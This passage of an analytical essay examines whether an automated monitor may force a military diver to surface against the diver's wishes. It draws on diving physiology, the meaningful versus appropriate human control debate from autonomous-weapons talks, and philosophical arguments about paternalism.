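# When an automated monitor may override a person's wishes to save their life, and what meaningful and appropriate human control require

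## The diver case and the terms of the question

Some automated systems monitor a person's body or behaviour and can intervene when that person's life is in danger. The person may not want the intervention, or may never have agreed to it. Doctors have long faced part of this problem when deciding whether to treat patients who refuse or cannot answer. With automation, a machine may determine, within seconds and far from any clinician, that a person can no longer decide for themselves.

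A *monitor* is an automated system that tracks a person's condition and can warn, call for help or act. The *monitored person* is the one whose life and wishes are at stake. A *remote supervisor* is another human who sees the monitor's output and may be able to intervene. An *override* is an action by the monitor, or by a human acting through it, that goes against the monitored person's present or earlier wishes or goes ahead without them.

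### The military diver

The running example comes from *Remote Monitoring of Military Divers*, a King's College London case study in an online tool that teaches AI ethics to people who build systems for British defence. The case describes a monitor that tracks a diver's physiology and performance during demanding work, such as special operations, to check that the diver can still make sound decisions. If the diver's judgment becomes impaired, the monitor can warn the diver or a remote observer.

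The project team in the case soon faces harder questions. Should the monitor ever make a decision by itself? If the diver's vital signs fall below some threshold, should it start a surfacing protocol (presumably an automatic ascent) or alert the other divers in the water? If only a human may start an emergency response, which human should it be? And may the monitoring party override the diver's autonomy and consent in a life-threatening situation "if they have not been specifically told not to"? The team links this last question to a choice between *meaningful* human control, which must be good enough for humans to be held responsible for the outcome, and *appropriate* human control, which varies with the use.

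The team took one lesson from collision avoidance systems in fast jets, which had clear safety benefits but were introduced slowly because pilots were reluctant to give up control. Divers might feel the same, so the team's provisional answer relies on agreement before the dive. The diver would decide whether a human, an AI or both do the monitoring, and whether the monitor may step in if the diver loses the ability to decide.

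The case comes from a tool that its makers present as a way to start discussion among developers. The tool is not UK Ministry of Defence policy, and it does not replace the risk assessment required by JSP 936, the Ministry's policy on AI. It began as a contract from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry's research arm. The Ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that Dstl invited bids in spring 2024 and that a King's College London team under the military ethicist David Whetham won, working with a partner organisation, Compass Ethics. Panel members agreed that nobody should use the tool as a box-ticking exercise.

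The case also names no product in service. The tool's home page, King's College London's *UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, says the makers hope to add anonymised real risk assessments later, which suggests that the present cases are illustrations. The closest publicly known equipment is probably a rebreather from the British supplier Avon Protection, which worked with Dstl and the Royal Norwegian Navy. According to Forces News' *Revolutionary diving suit redefines deep sea military operations*, the rebreather lets a commander see a diver's location, heart rate and temperature. This falls well short of a machine that assesses the diver's judgement, and even further short of one that brings the diver to the surface.

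### Closed-loop adaptive systems

King's College London classes the diver's monitor as a closed-loop adaptive system. In such a system, sensors measure the person, software estimates their state, and the system changes something in response. The sensors then measure the effect of that change, which closes the loop.

Dstl's *Ethics for Closed-Loop Adaptive Systems*, an invitation to bid for research, explains why the Ministry wants such systems. Wearable sensors could track and support personnel through heavy workload and fatigue, and could signal to a machine how much help its operator needs at that moment. Dstl hopes that human and machine together will outperform either alone. Dstl calls the ethical and security background "nascent" and asks for interviews with personnel of various ranks about whether they would wear such sensors, on duty and off. Another case in the tool, King's College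 London's *Digital Dog Tags*, describes a similar device that learns what is normal for one individual in different settings, including stressful ones, so that it can flag departures from that person's baseline.

In most of these applications, the system adjusts the work to suit the person, for example by simplifying a display or taking over a task. In the diver case, the system may change the person's position in the water, and Dstl's description of supporting performance does not obviously cover this.

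### How a diver loses judgement first

Divers often fail to notice their own decline because several diving hazards impair judgement before they cause unconsciousness. A monitor is useful partly for this reason.

Most of these hazards come from breathing gas under pressure. A diver is under one atmosphere at the surface, and roughly every ten metres of seawater adds another. The body responds to the *partial pressure* of each gas, which is its share of the mixture multiplied by the total pressure, so a mixture that is harmless at the surface can be toxic at depth. Many military divers also use a rebreather, which recycles exhaled gas by removing carbon dioxide and adding oxygen, and either function can fail. *An unblinded training exposure to hypoxia enhances subsequent hypoxia awareness* (Allocco, van Waart and colleagues, 2025) cites French military records in attributing two-thirds of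 military rebreather accidents to too little oxygen, too much oxygen or too much carbon dioxide.

Their experiment shows that low oxygen (hypoxia) can impair divers without their noticing. Twenty seated divers breathed from a rebreather with its oxygen feed off while they identified playing cards, one every six seconds. The researchers stopped six sessions because of errors and the other fourteen because the diver no longer responded to the cards. Nobody had lost consciousness. Five minutes afterwards, eight of the twenty recalled making no mistakes. Divers stopped responding at blood oxygen levels ranging from 85% down to 43%, so the same reading can indicate quite different degrees of impairment in different people.

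At least a month later, these divers took a second test, along with 18 others who had only read a leaflet on the symptoms. All of them did a virtual-reality dive and were told to switch to reserve gas if they felt hypoxic. In the leaflet group, 6 of 18 switched before their blood oxygen fell to 70%, compared with 18 of the 20 who had felt hypoxia before. So experience helps a good deal, at least over a month or two. But both groups were dry and sitting still, and Allocco and colleagues expect immersion and exertion to leave a diver less time to act.

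Excess carbon dioxide (hypercapnia) builds up when the scrubber fails or the diver breathes too little for how hard they are working. Babbage, van Waart and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a prior hypercapnia experience on recognition of hypercapnia in divers*, list impaired thinking, breathlessness and a higher risk of oxygen toxicity among its effects. A military medical manual, JSOM's *PJ MED OPS Handbook 8th Ed*, describes a decline from confusion and sleepiness to unconsciousness, and warns that plentiful oxygen can hide the early symptoms.

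Oxygen toxicity fits the pattern less well. The review *Physiological monitoring to prevent diving disorders* (Beatty, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports that oxygen pressures above 1.3 atmospheres endanger a submerged diver's brain. Tunnel vision, twitching, confusion or agitation may come first, but the first sign may be a convulsion. In that case there is no earlier period of poor judgement and no time to consult the diver.

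Narcosis is an intoxication-like effect of nitrogen under pressure. According to *Heliox at 4 ATA Reduces Error Rates Compared to Trimix and Air*, symptoms usually appear at about four atmospheres, or roughly 30 metres down, and a helium-oxygen mixture reduces errors. In *Cognitive risk during underwater exposure*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify the main hazard as confidence that stays high while performance falls. Asking divers whether they are impaired may therefore not settle the matter, because they may sincerely answer that all is well. An automated monitor may not settle it either, since Zhao and colleagues know of no validated tool that continuously tracks a diver's cognitive state.

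### Why an ascent can injure or kill

Bringing an impaired diver to the surface can injure them, even though it seems the obvious way to rescue them. Air in the lungs expands as the pressure drops. If the diver holds their breath or something blocks the airway, the expanding air can tear lung tissue and push bubbles into the arteries, where they can cut off blood to the brain. This is called an arterial gas embolism, and Merck Manuals' *Comparison of Gas Embolism and Decompression Sickness* notes that an ascent from as little as a metre can cause one.

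Decompression sickness usually takes longer to appear. It occurs when pressure falls too fast and gas that dissolved in the body at depth forms bubbles. The National Academies' *Emerging Science and Technology to Address Naval Undersea Medicine Needs* (2024) lists effects ranging from sore joints and numbness to vertigo, chest pain and difficulty breathing. Divers guard against it by limiting depth and time and by rising slowly, with stops where the dive requires them. An emergency ascent may skip those stops.

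Ascending also worsens a diver's oxygen shortage. Beatty and colleagues count a breathing gas as hypoxic when its oxygen pressure is below 0.16 atmospheres. If a faulty valve has let the oxygen in a rebreather fall to 10% of the mixture, a diver at 20 metres, where the total pressure is three atmospheres, can still function because the oxygen pressure is 0.30 atmospheres. At the surface it is 0.10. A monitor that detected the fault and started an ascent without first changing the gas could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

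Beatty and colleagues discuss 263 US Navy diving mishaps from 1993 to 2002, of which 122 were decompression sickness, 97 were gas embolism and only five were oxygen toxicity. These figures make it hard to treat surfacing as the safe default, though they don't measure the risk of a forced ascent, because every dive ends in an ascent and few involve a gas fault. Mishaps of all kinds are also rare. Between 2008 and 2015 there were fewer than ten a year in about 115,000 annual dives, so a monitor would nearly always be watching people who are in no danger.

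Specialists have disagreed about how to rescue a diver even when the diver is plainly unable to make decisions. In 2012 the diving committee of the Undersea and Hyperbaric Medical Society advised rescuers to wait for the jerking phase of a convulsion to pass before surfacing a diver whose mouthpiece was still in place. A NATO medical panel reviewed that advice in 2018 and recommended bringing unconscious military divers up at once. As *Rescue of a submerged convulsing diver* (2019) explains, the panel found little evidence for waiting. Animal studies suggested that a seizure seldom closes the airway completely, and the panel doubted that divers could learn to manage an airway underwater. It also wanted a rule that people could follow in an emergency. The dispute was about which course was more likely to kill the diver, and the diver's wishes played no part in it.

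### Autonomy, consent and capacity

*Autonomy* is a person's authority to make the decisions that shape their own life. Decisions about one's own body are central to it. Service personnel give up some of this authority when they enlist. But in King's College London's *What does "informed consent" mean?*, the tool's makers hold that a principle of least restrictive means still applies, which means any interference should be the mildest that works. On that view, an order to dive does not by itself permit a machine to take over the diver's ascent.

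*Informed consent* is agreement that meets four conditions, which King's College London takes from bioethics:

- Capacity: the person is able to make the decision.
- Information: the person has the relevant facts, including what nobody yet knows about a new technology.
- Understanding: the person has actually grasped those facts and weighed the risks and benefits. Clinicians often check by asking patients to repeat the content back.
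- Voluntariness: the person agrees freely, without coercion, undue pressure or manipulation.

Military life makes some of these conditions harder to meet. Secrecy may limit what a diver can learn about the monitor, and a diver whose commander and teammates all want it switched on may not feel free to decline. King's College London acknowledges that nobody can say exactly how much pressure makes consent invalid.

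*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice. A person has or lacks it for a particular decision at a particular time. A diver who can no longer work out a decompression schedule may still understand that staying down could be fatal, and be able to say what they want. Adults are presumed to have capacity. King's College London expects capacity to be in doubt far less often among service members than among the general public. That seems right for the briefing room, where the diver gives consent, but it does not apply to a diver on a failing rebreather, whose capacity is in question.

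The diver case would let a diver authorise intervention after "complete or partial loss of cognitive ability". This condition is too loose, because a person with partial loss may still have capacity. A diver who is cold, tired and mildly affected by narcosis has lost some cognitive ability but may still be entitled to refuse.

### What the diver has said

The condition of not having been "specifically told not to" obscures morally important differences. A diver may have consented in advance, refused in advance, or said nothing, or may be refusing now.

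| Situation | Example | What an automatic ascent would be |
|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance | Before the dive, the diver agreed to an ascent if they became incapable | The diver's own plan, provided the condition really holds |
| Silence | Nobody asked, or the diver never answered | A guess about what the diver would want |
| Refusal in advance | Before the dive, the diver ruled out any automatic ascent | An act against a wish that the diver formed with a clear head |
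| Refusal now | At depth, the diver cancels the ascent or signals to stay down | An act against a wish that may or may not come from a capable person |

The team treats a diver's silence differently in its question and its proposed answer. In the question, the monitoring party might act unless the diver has forbidden it. In the proposed answer, the diver must agree beforehand to any intervention, so the monitoring party may not act if the diver has said nothing. For a diver who never considered the matter, the choice between these rules may decide whether anyone intervenes.

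A present refusal can also follow any of the other three. The hardest case is probably the diver who agreed on deck to an ascent and then fights it at depth. Either this is the kind of confused resistance the earlier agreement was meant to cover, or the diver has a good reason to stay down that the sensors cannot detect, such as an unfinished decompression stop.

### What the monitor can do

The answer also depends on how the monitor responds. It can warn the diver, which leaves the decision to the diver. It can call another person, which takes away some of the diver's privacy and brings in a second judgement. Or it can act on the diver's body or equipment, for example by starting an ascent. A strong objection to this last response may have little force against a warning light.

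Warnings also often work. In the virtual dive that Allocco and colleagues ran, 14 divers failed to notice their hypoxia before their blood oxygen reached 70%. A light in their display then turned red, and all 14 were still able to switch gas, taking under six seconds on average. An earlier experiment, *Hypoxia signatures in closed-circuit rebreather divers* (Popa, Kutz and colleagues, 2022), tested 20 divers under heavier mental load, and Allocco and colleagues put the response rate to a prompt there lower, at 85%. The case for intervening directly is strongest when a diver does not respond to a warning or the warning comes too late.

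Calling a human raises the question of which human, and for which decision. People often say a human is "in the loop" if they must approve each step, and "on the loop" if they watch and can step in. King's College London's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* gives the example of an air-to-air missile that a pilot launches and that then steers itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the launch, but not if it covers only the final approach. Similarly, if a diver agrees on deck to an automatic ascent and the monitor later carries it out without human involvement, there is a human in the loop only if the loop includes the agreement on deck.

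## What meaningful and appropriate human control each require

The project team in the diver case expected its answer about overriding a diver to depend on whether it aimed for meaningful or appropriate human control. Most thinking about both kinds comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. In that debate, a commander or operator ought to have control, and somebody else's life is at stake. With the diver's monitor, the person who ought to have control may also be the person whose life is at stake, which limits how much either notion can help the team.

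### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use in 2013, when Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, used it in a report on autonomy in UK weapon systems. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) records that by 2014 it was a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons. The principle was that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. One worry was a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine kills someone unlawfully and no human had enough control over the act to deserve the blame.

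Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but engineers could do little with it because nobody had worked out what made control meaningful. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with ways in which control can fall short of being meaningful. Someone may be "in the loop" but only press a button by reflex when a light comes on, or they may have real influence over a machine but misjudge what it can do. A remote supervisor who sends a diver up whenever an alarm sounds, with no means of checking the alarm, is in much the same position as the person pressing the button.

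### The theory of responsibility behind it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is *compatibilist*, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing. This suited their purpose because, if responsibility required a special human power to decide free of all causes, handing any part of a decision to a machine might remove that responsibility.

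According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if they have *guidance control* over it, which has two conditions:

- Reason-responsiveness: the process that led to the action would recognise strong reasons to act otherwise, and act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances.
- Ownership: the process is the person's own. They see that their choices affect the world, they see that others may praise or blame them for it, and they have good evidence for both beliefs.

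Someone with agoraphobia may know that they should go out and help an injured stranger, and still be unable to leave the house. Their decision process does not respond to reasons well enough, so they are not to blame. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons well, but through a process that belongs to somebody else. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin toss as their way of deciding, so they cannot blame it for the result. A commander who chooses to rely on a monitor is in a similar position, as long as they know what they are relying on.

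### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which humans act, so they apply reason-responsiveness to the people and the machine together. Their *tracking* condition requires this combined system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software are involved.

They took the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, a tennis viewer sees Federer about to win a final, switches off and concludes that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's final. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but the viewer doesn't know that Federer won, because they would have believed it even if he had lost.

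In the diver case, the fact that matters is whether the diver can still decide. A monitor tracks it if both of these statements hold:

- If the diver could still decide, the monitor would not classify them as incapable.
- If the diver could no longer decide, the monitor would classify them as incapable.

A monitor can produce *false overrides*, which are overrides of people who were in no danger or could still decide, and it can also miss divers who need help. It doesn't have to avoid every such error. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

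Good test results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. An image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A diver's monitor could go wrong in the same way if its makers trained it on recordings in which nearly all the incapacitated divers had stopped moving. It might flag a diver who is keeping still on purpose, which military divers presumably sometimes need to do.

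The tracking condition requires a system to sense the world correctly and to respond to what the relevant people have reason to want. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. Suppose a diver has agreed to an automatic ascent except during a decompression stop. A monitor that cannot represent that exception fails the tracking condition, even if it reads the diver's state perfectly.

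Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the conditions in which a system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, automatic ascents might be allowed only on dives that need no decompression stops. This would remove one consideration the monitor might miss, but not the risk of gas embolism.

### Tracing

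Ownership becomes the *tracing* condition. At least one human who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects.

On this view, responsibility for an outcome can come from an earlier action. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving responsibly when they crash, but they are still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the person who drugged it would be responsible.

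Aviation is a closer parallel to the diver's case. In a split-second emergency, pilots by default defer to the collision avoidance system, though they can overrule it. Van den Hoven argues that pilots therefore have a duty, before relying on a system, to check or have others check that it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. On this view, people would exercise much of their control over an automatic ascent before the dive, by examining what the monitor will do and under what conditions.

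Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. For example, the engineers may know that the monitor gives poor readings during hard exercise but assume that the dive supervisor will allow for this. The supervisor may accept responsibility for the divers but think that the readings are sound. Neither of them then both understands the machine and feels answerable for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure between programmers and military commanders, and they count it as a responsibility gap. They recommend training as well as better machines, because tracing depends on what people know and are ready to answer for.

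### Whose reasons the system should track

The most important gap in the theory for the diver's case is that the tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. A system may therefore be under meaningful human control while it disregards its operator, if it responds well enough to the reasons of designers, legislators or others.

In a 2020 paper on cars that can switch between manual and automated driving, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. Immediate intentions, such as a driver's intention to overtake now, are the closest. Plans, such as getting home by six, are more distant, and general aims and norms, such as keeping the roads safe, are more distant still. The distant reasons may belong to the driver, a manufacturer or society at large. So a car that prevents a driver from overtaking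 recklessly can still be under meaningful human control, because it goes against the driver's immediate intention but responds to a more distant reason, which may be the driver's own.

This helps describe the diver who agreed on deck to an ascent but resists it at depth. The resistance expresses an immediate intention, while the agreement was a plan that may rest on a general wish to come home alive. A monitor that continues the ascent follows the diver's more distant reasons, whereas one that stops follows the most immediate.

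But a reason's distance from the action does not determine its authority. The navy's policy of losing no divers to preventable accidents is more distant than anything the diver said on deck. A monitor that enforced this policy against a diver who had refused automatic ascents in advance would also be following a distant human reason. Most people would see a large moral difference between holding someone to their own plan and holding them to somebody else's. To draw that distinction, the team needs a view about who is entitled to decide, which the scale does not provide.

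### How "appropriate" entered policy and law

Campaigners spoke of meaningful control, but defence ministries mostly preferred words that left the amount of control open. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and setting. A commander can exercise this judgement before launch, and the directive does not require control of the machine at every moment. The UK's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", and rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement.

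In a 2019 paper for NATO, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of Dstl came closer to a test that a designer could use by describing meaningful control in terms of time and information. As Liu and Xu summarise it, humans must be able to make informed choices early enough to bring about a wanted result or prevent harm. A remote supervisor who learns of a diver's convulsion after it has ended does not have control in this sense, even if they have formal authority.

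European law combines the two approaches. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, including by understanding a system's limits, staying aware that they may over-trust it, disregarding its output and stopping it. These requirements concern the quality of oversight. The article also requires oversight to fit the system, with measures proportionate to its risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act excludes systems built and used solely for military purposes, so it would not cover the diver's monitor, though it might well apply to a civilian version.

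### The dispute over wording at the UN

The UN talks show that small differences in wording can hide a real disagreement. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 draft that would have banned weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), by the CCW GGE on LAWS, still had nearly the same phrase. At the final session in 2026, the chair proposed "control and human judgment", which removed "human" from before "control".

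In an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that humans must control a weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The UK's delegate also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may need. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to modify both words in the text.

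Singapore's delegate raised a practical difficulty with a proposal that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. No human, the delegate said, could intervene meaningfully against incoming missiles that arrive within seconds. The same difficulty applies to divers. The International Committee of the Red Cross may have offered the most useful formulation. It reads the laws of war as requiring humans to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, though not necessarily the weapon directly. By control, it means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

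The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Another United Nations transcript shows that a few hours earlier, Turkey's delegate had stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. In November, states agreed to start drafting rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

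None of this binds the makers of a diver's monitor, which is not a weapon, but the team still has to answer the question that divided the delegates. Must a human be able to step in while the machine acts, or is it enough that humans decided beforehand what it would do?

### Whether the two notions compete

The training tool's card *What is the difference between "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human control"?* defines meaningful control by the quality and depth of control in every application. It lists predictable behaviour, transparent decisions and a human ability to intervene as the three main elements. Appropriate control, in the card's definition, adjusts the amount of oversight to the use, with more for risky or critical decisions and less for systems of proven reliability. The card's citations are less dependable, and one credits a book to a "University of Oxford Press".

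The contrast between meaningful and appropriate control is a reasonable starting point, but it makes meaningful control sound more uniform than its main theorists intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it depends on context and norms, and expect a healthcare robot to respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot would. The campaigners do not insist on the distinction. Article 36, the group that popularised "meaningful human control", put "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" in brackets after that phrase, as an equivalent, in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also treats the description of the control as more important than the name.

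"Meaningful" and "appropriate" seem best treated as answers to different questions. "Meaningful" describes what control must achieve: a system that responds to human reasons and a human who can rightly answer for it. "Appropriate" describes which arrangement will achieve that in a given use. A system can fail both requirements at once. For example, a supervisor who watches a screen throughout a routine dive in a training pool may be providing more oversight than the dive needs, and if they cannot interpret the screen, their control is not meaningful either.

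An automatic ascent that nobody can stop appears to fail the card's version of meaningful control, which includes the ability to intervene. It could pass Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version if the monitor tracks the right reasons and someone who understood it accepted responsibility beforehand. So a team that aims for "meaningful" control still has to choose between versions that conflict in this case.

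### Objections to each notion

Critics most often complain that "meaningful" is vague. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out in 2016 that one state could take it to require human approval of each action, another a human veto, and a third only human involvement in the original programming. She also saw an advantage in this vagueness, since it lets states agree on something while the technology is still changing. That may be useful to diplomats, but it gives engineers little guidance.

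Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from tracking and tracing to give engineers more guidance. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties also apply fairly easily to the diver.

| Property | What it might mean for the diver's monitor |
|---|---|
| An explicit range of morally significant situations in which the system should operate | A written list of the dives and emergencies in which it may start an ascent |
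| Compatible representations held by humans and machine | Diver, supervisor and monitor all mean the same thing by "incapable" |
| Responsibility in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system | Nobody blames a supervisor for an ascent that they had no time to stop |
| Explicit links between the machine's actions and humans who are aware of their responsibility | The record of each ascent names the person who approved the rule behind it |

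This removes much of the vagueness. The remaining disagreement is mostly moral, about which reasons are relevant, and no definition of control could settle it.

Critics usually object that "appropriate" can permit almost anything. A manufacturer that finds live supervision expensive can declare that a briefing before the dive is all the control the context requires. Bangladesh's delegate similarly warned at the United Nations that the draft's loose phrasing could make essential safeguards optional. Canada's delegate, by contrast, did not think every listed measure was required. The Red Cross treated the measures as a minimum, with all of them required even if the details varied with each weapon.

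A fixed minimum with variable details seems to be the right answer to the objection, though it works only if the minimum survives. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays an anonymously sourced report that American and Russian diplomats secured the deletion of a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation in the last 15 hours of the September talks. A minimum written for weapons also needs some thought before anyone applies it to a diver's monitor. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep two safeguards in the draft: only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters, and it must be possible to deactivate the system. For the monitor, the first might mean that software cannot loosen its own threshold during a dive. The second is harder to transfer because the person best placed to switch the monitor off is the diver, whose judgement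 is in doubt.

Other critics think meaningful control requires too much. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that it assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them. They would replace it with a version of *mission command*, in which a leader sets the aim and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to carry it out. Their criticism is fair against those who want a human decision just before each attack, but much weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who allow a human to exercise control from a distance and in advance. The proposal resembles the plan in the diver case, where someone sets the terms before the dive and the monitor acts within them. In a navy, however, the diver's commander would normally set the aim and the acceptable risk.

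### What this means for the diver

A standard of meaningful control would rule out some ways of overriding a diver who has not forbidden intervention. It excludes a monitor that wrongly treats a motionless diver as incapacitated, one that cannot take account of the diver's instructions, and an arrangement in which everyone assumes that somebody else understands the machine. It does not settle what the monitor should do when the diver has left no instructions. The monitor will then act on someone else's reasons, probably the navy's, which the theory permits because those are also human reasons.

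A standard of appropriate control would require the team to consider each hazard separately. Two of the card's factors, the high stakes and the monitor's unproven reliability, favour more human oversight, but waiting for a human also carries a risk. A convulsion may come without warning, while a gradual build-up of carbon dioxide may leave time to consult a supervisor. The team could reasonably let the monitor give warnings on its own but require much stronger evidence before it starts an ascent.

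Meeting both standards does not show that an override is justified. Suppose a reliable monitor reports a dangerous fault, and a well-trained supervisor sees that the diver is fully capable and has refused any forced ascent. The supervisor brings the diver up anyway and accepts full responsibility. The control was meaningful, and arguably appropriate for such a serious risk, but the diver can still object that the decision was theirs to make. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly hold that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control of it. Their conditions identify who should answer for an act but do not determine whether the act was wrong.

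In the weapons debate, nobody argues that the target should control the weapon, so it is natural to ask only whether a human or a machine decides. The diver, however, claims that the decision should be the diver's own. Adding a supervisor does not meet that claim, and an override by a conscientious supervisor may wrong the diver as much as an override by a machine. Whether it does depends on when anyone may act against a person's wishes for that person's own good.

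## Deciding whether acting against a person's wishes can be justified

Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good without their consent. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the person need not have objected and may not even know about it. So a monitor that brings a diver to the surface for their own good acts paternalistically even if the diver never expressed a view. Few philosophers think paternalism is always wrong or always acceptable. They disagree mainly about whether it can be right to overrule someone who understands what they are doing.

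### Mill's unsafe bridge

The debate usually starts with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is never a sufficient reason. He also thought that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, anyone may seize them and turn them back. He argued that this hardly infringes their liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and they do not want to fall into the river.

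Mill held that when crossing an unsafe bridge might harm someone but is not certain to, only that person can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may warn them but not stop them. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly.

A diver's monitor will rarely establish anything with certainty, because the same blood oxygen reading can accompany quite different degrees of impairment. The case for force will therefore usually depend on Mill's exceptions. Delirium fairly describes severe narcosis or oxygen shortage. "Absorption" needs more care, because a diver concentrating hard on a task is absorbed in it, and that alone should not take away their right to decide.

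Mill accepted warnings more readily. He would let the state require labels on poison, because no buyer can wish to be unaware of the danger. By the same reasoning, a monitor could warn a diver who had not asked for warnings, as long as the warning did not dangerously distract them.

Mill would not enforce a contract by which someone sells themselves into slavery, because the seller would be using their freedom to give up all future freedom. He did not extend this argument to every risk of death, since he would let an adult who had been warned walk onto the unsafe bridge. Death also ends all future choice, so extending the argument might justify any life-saving override as protecting the person's freedom, but it would also justify stopping every dangerous climb and dive.

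### Soft and hard paternalism

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a general test from the bridge example. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he points out that the officer who seizes the walker cannot know whether the walker wants to take the risk, so the officer may stop them to find out. If the walker understands the danger and still wants to cross, the officer must let them go.

*Soft paternalism* permits interference when a person's choice is not informed, not voluntary or not competent, or to find out whether it meets those conditions. *Hard paternalism* would sometimes also permit interference with a choice that meets all three.

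Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, reduced by ignorance, pressure, strong emotion and alcohol. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on their eggs thinking it is salt has not chosen to eat arsenic, so stopping them is like protecting them from someone else's choice. Feinberg would also let an onlooker use force to stop a man from chopping off his own hand, presuming that he is not acting voluntarily because hardly anyone would do so. The man must be able to rebut that presumption before a tribunal, which would ask whether the choice was really his, not whether it was wise.

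Feinberg lists five considerations that bear on whether a risk is reasonable:

- how likely the harm is
- how serious it would be
- how likely the person is to achieve the goal for which they are taking the risk
- how much that goal matters to them
- whether there is a safer way to achieve it

A diver's monitor might estimate the first two but will usually have no information about the other three. For example, a diver who stays down to free a trapped teammate may produce much the same readings as one who stays down because they are confused.

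Soft paternalism is also harder to practise underwater than on a bridge. The officer can hold the walker for a minute, ask a question and let go. A forced ascent ends the dive and may cause a gas embolism, so it is a poor way to find out what the diver wants. The closest equivalents to the officer's question are a prompt the diver can answer or a teammate who swims over to check. Soft paternalism therefore supports asking first, and forcing an immediate ascent only if the diver cannot answer or the delay would probably be fatal.

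Feinberg thought that even Mill could accept a paternalism this weak, but Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), called it "a very severe hedging" of the ban Mill meant to assert. A stricter position than Feinberg's would treat personal sovereignty like national sovereignty. Arneson notes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a sovereign country is entitled to run its affairs on the basis of delusions. Likewise, competent adults would keep the right to decide even when they are impulsive or misinformed. A tired diver who still had capacity could then refuse help for a careless reason, and nobody could rightly stop them. Arneson does not defend this view, but he thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly.

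### What rational people would agree to

A different approach is to ask which restrictions people would accept in advance. Gerald Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that because everyone knows they are sometimes ignorant, tempted or frightened, it would be rational for them to take out "social insurance policies" against their own worst decisions. He thinks these policies would cover decisions that are dangerous and irreversible, decisions made under extreme psychological pressure, and dangers that people fail to appreciate. An impaired diver's decision to stay down could involve all three.

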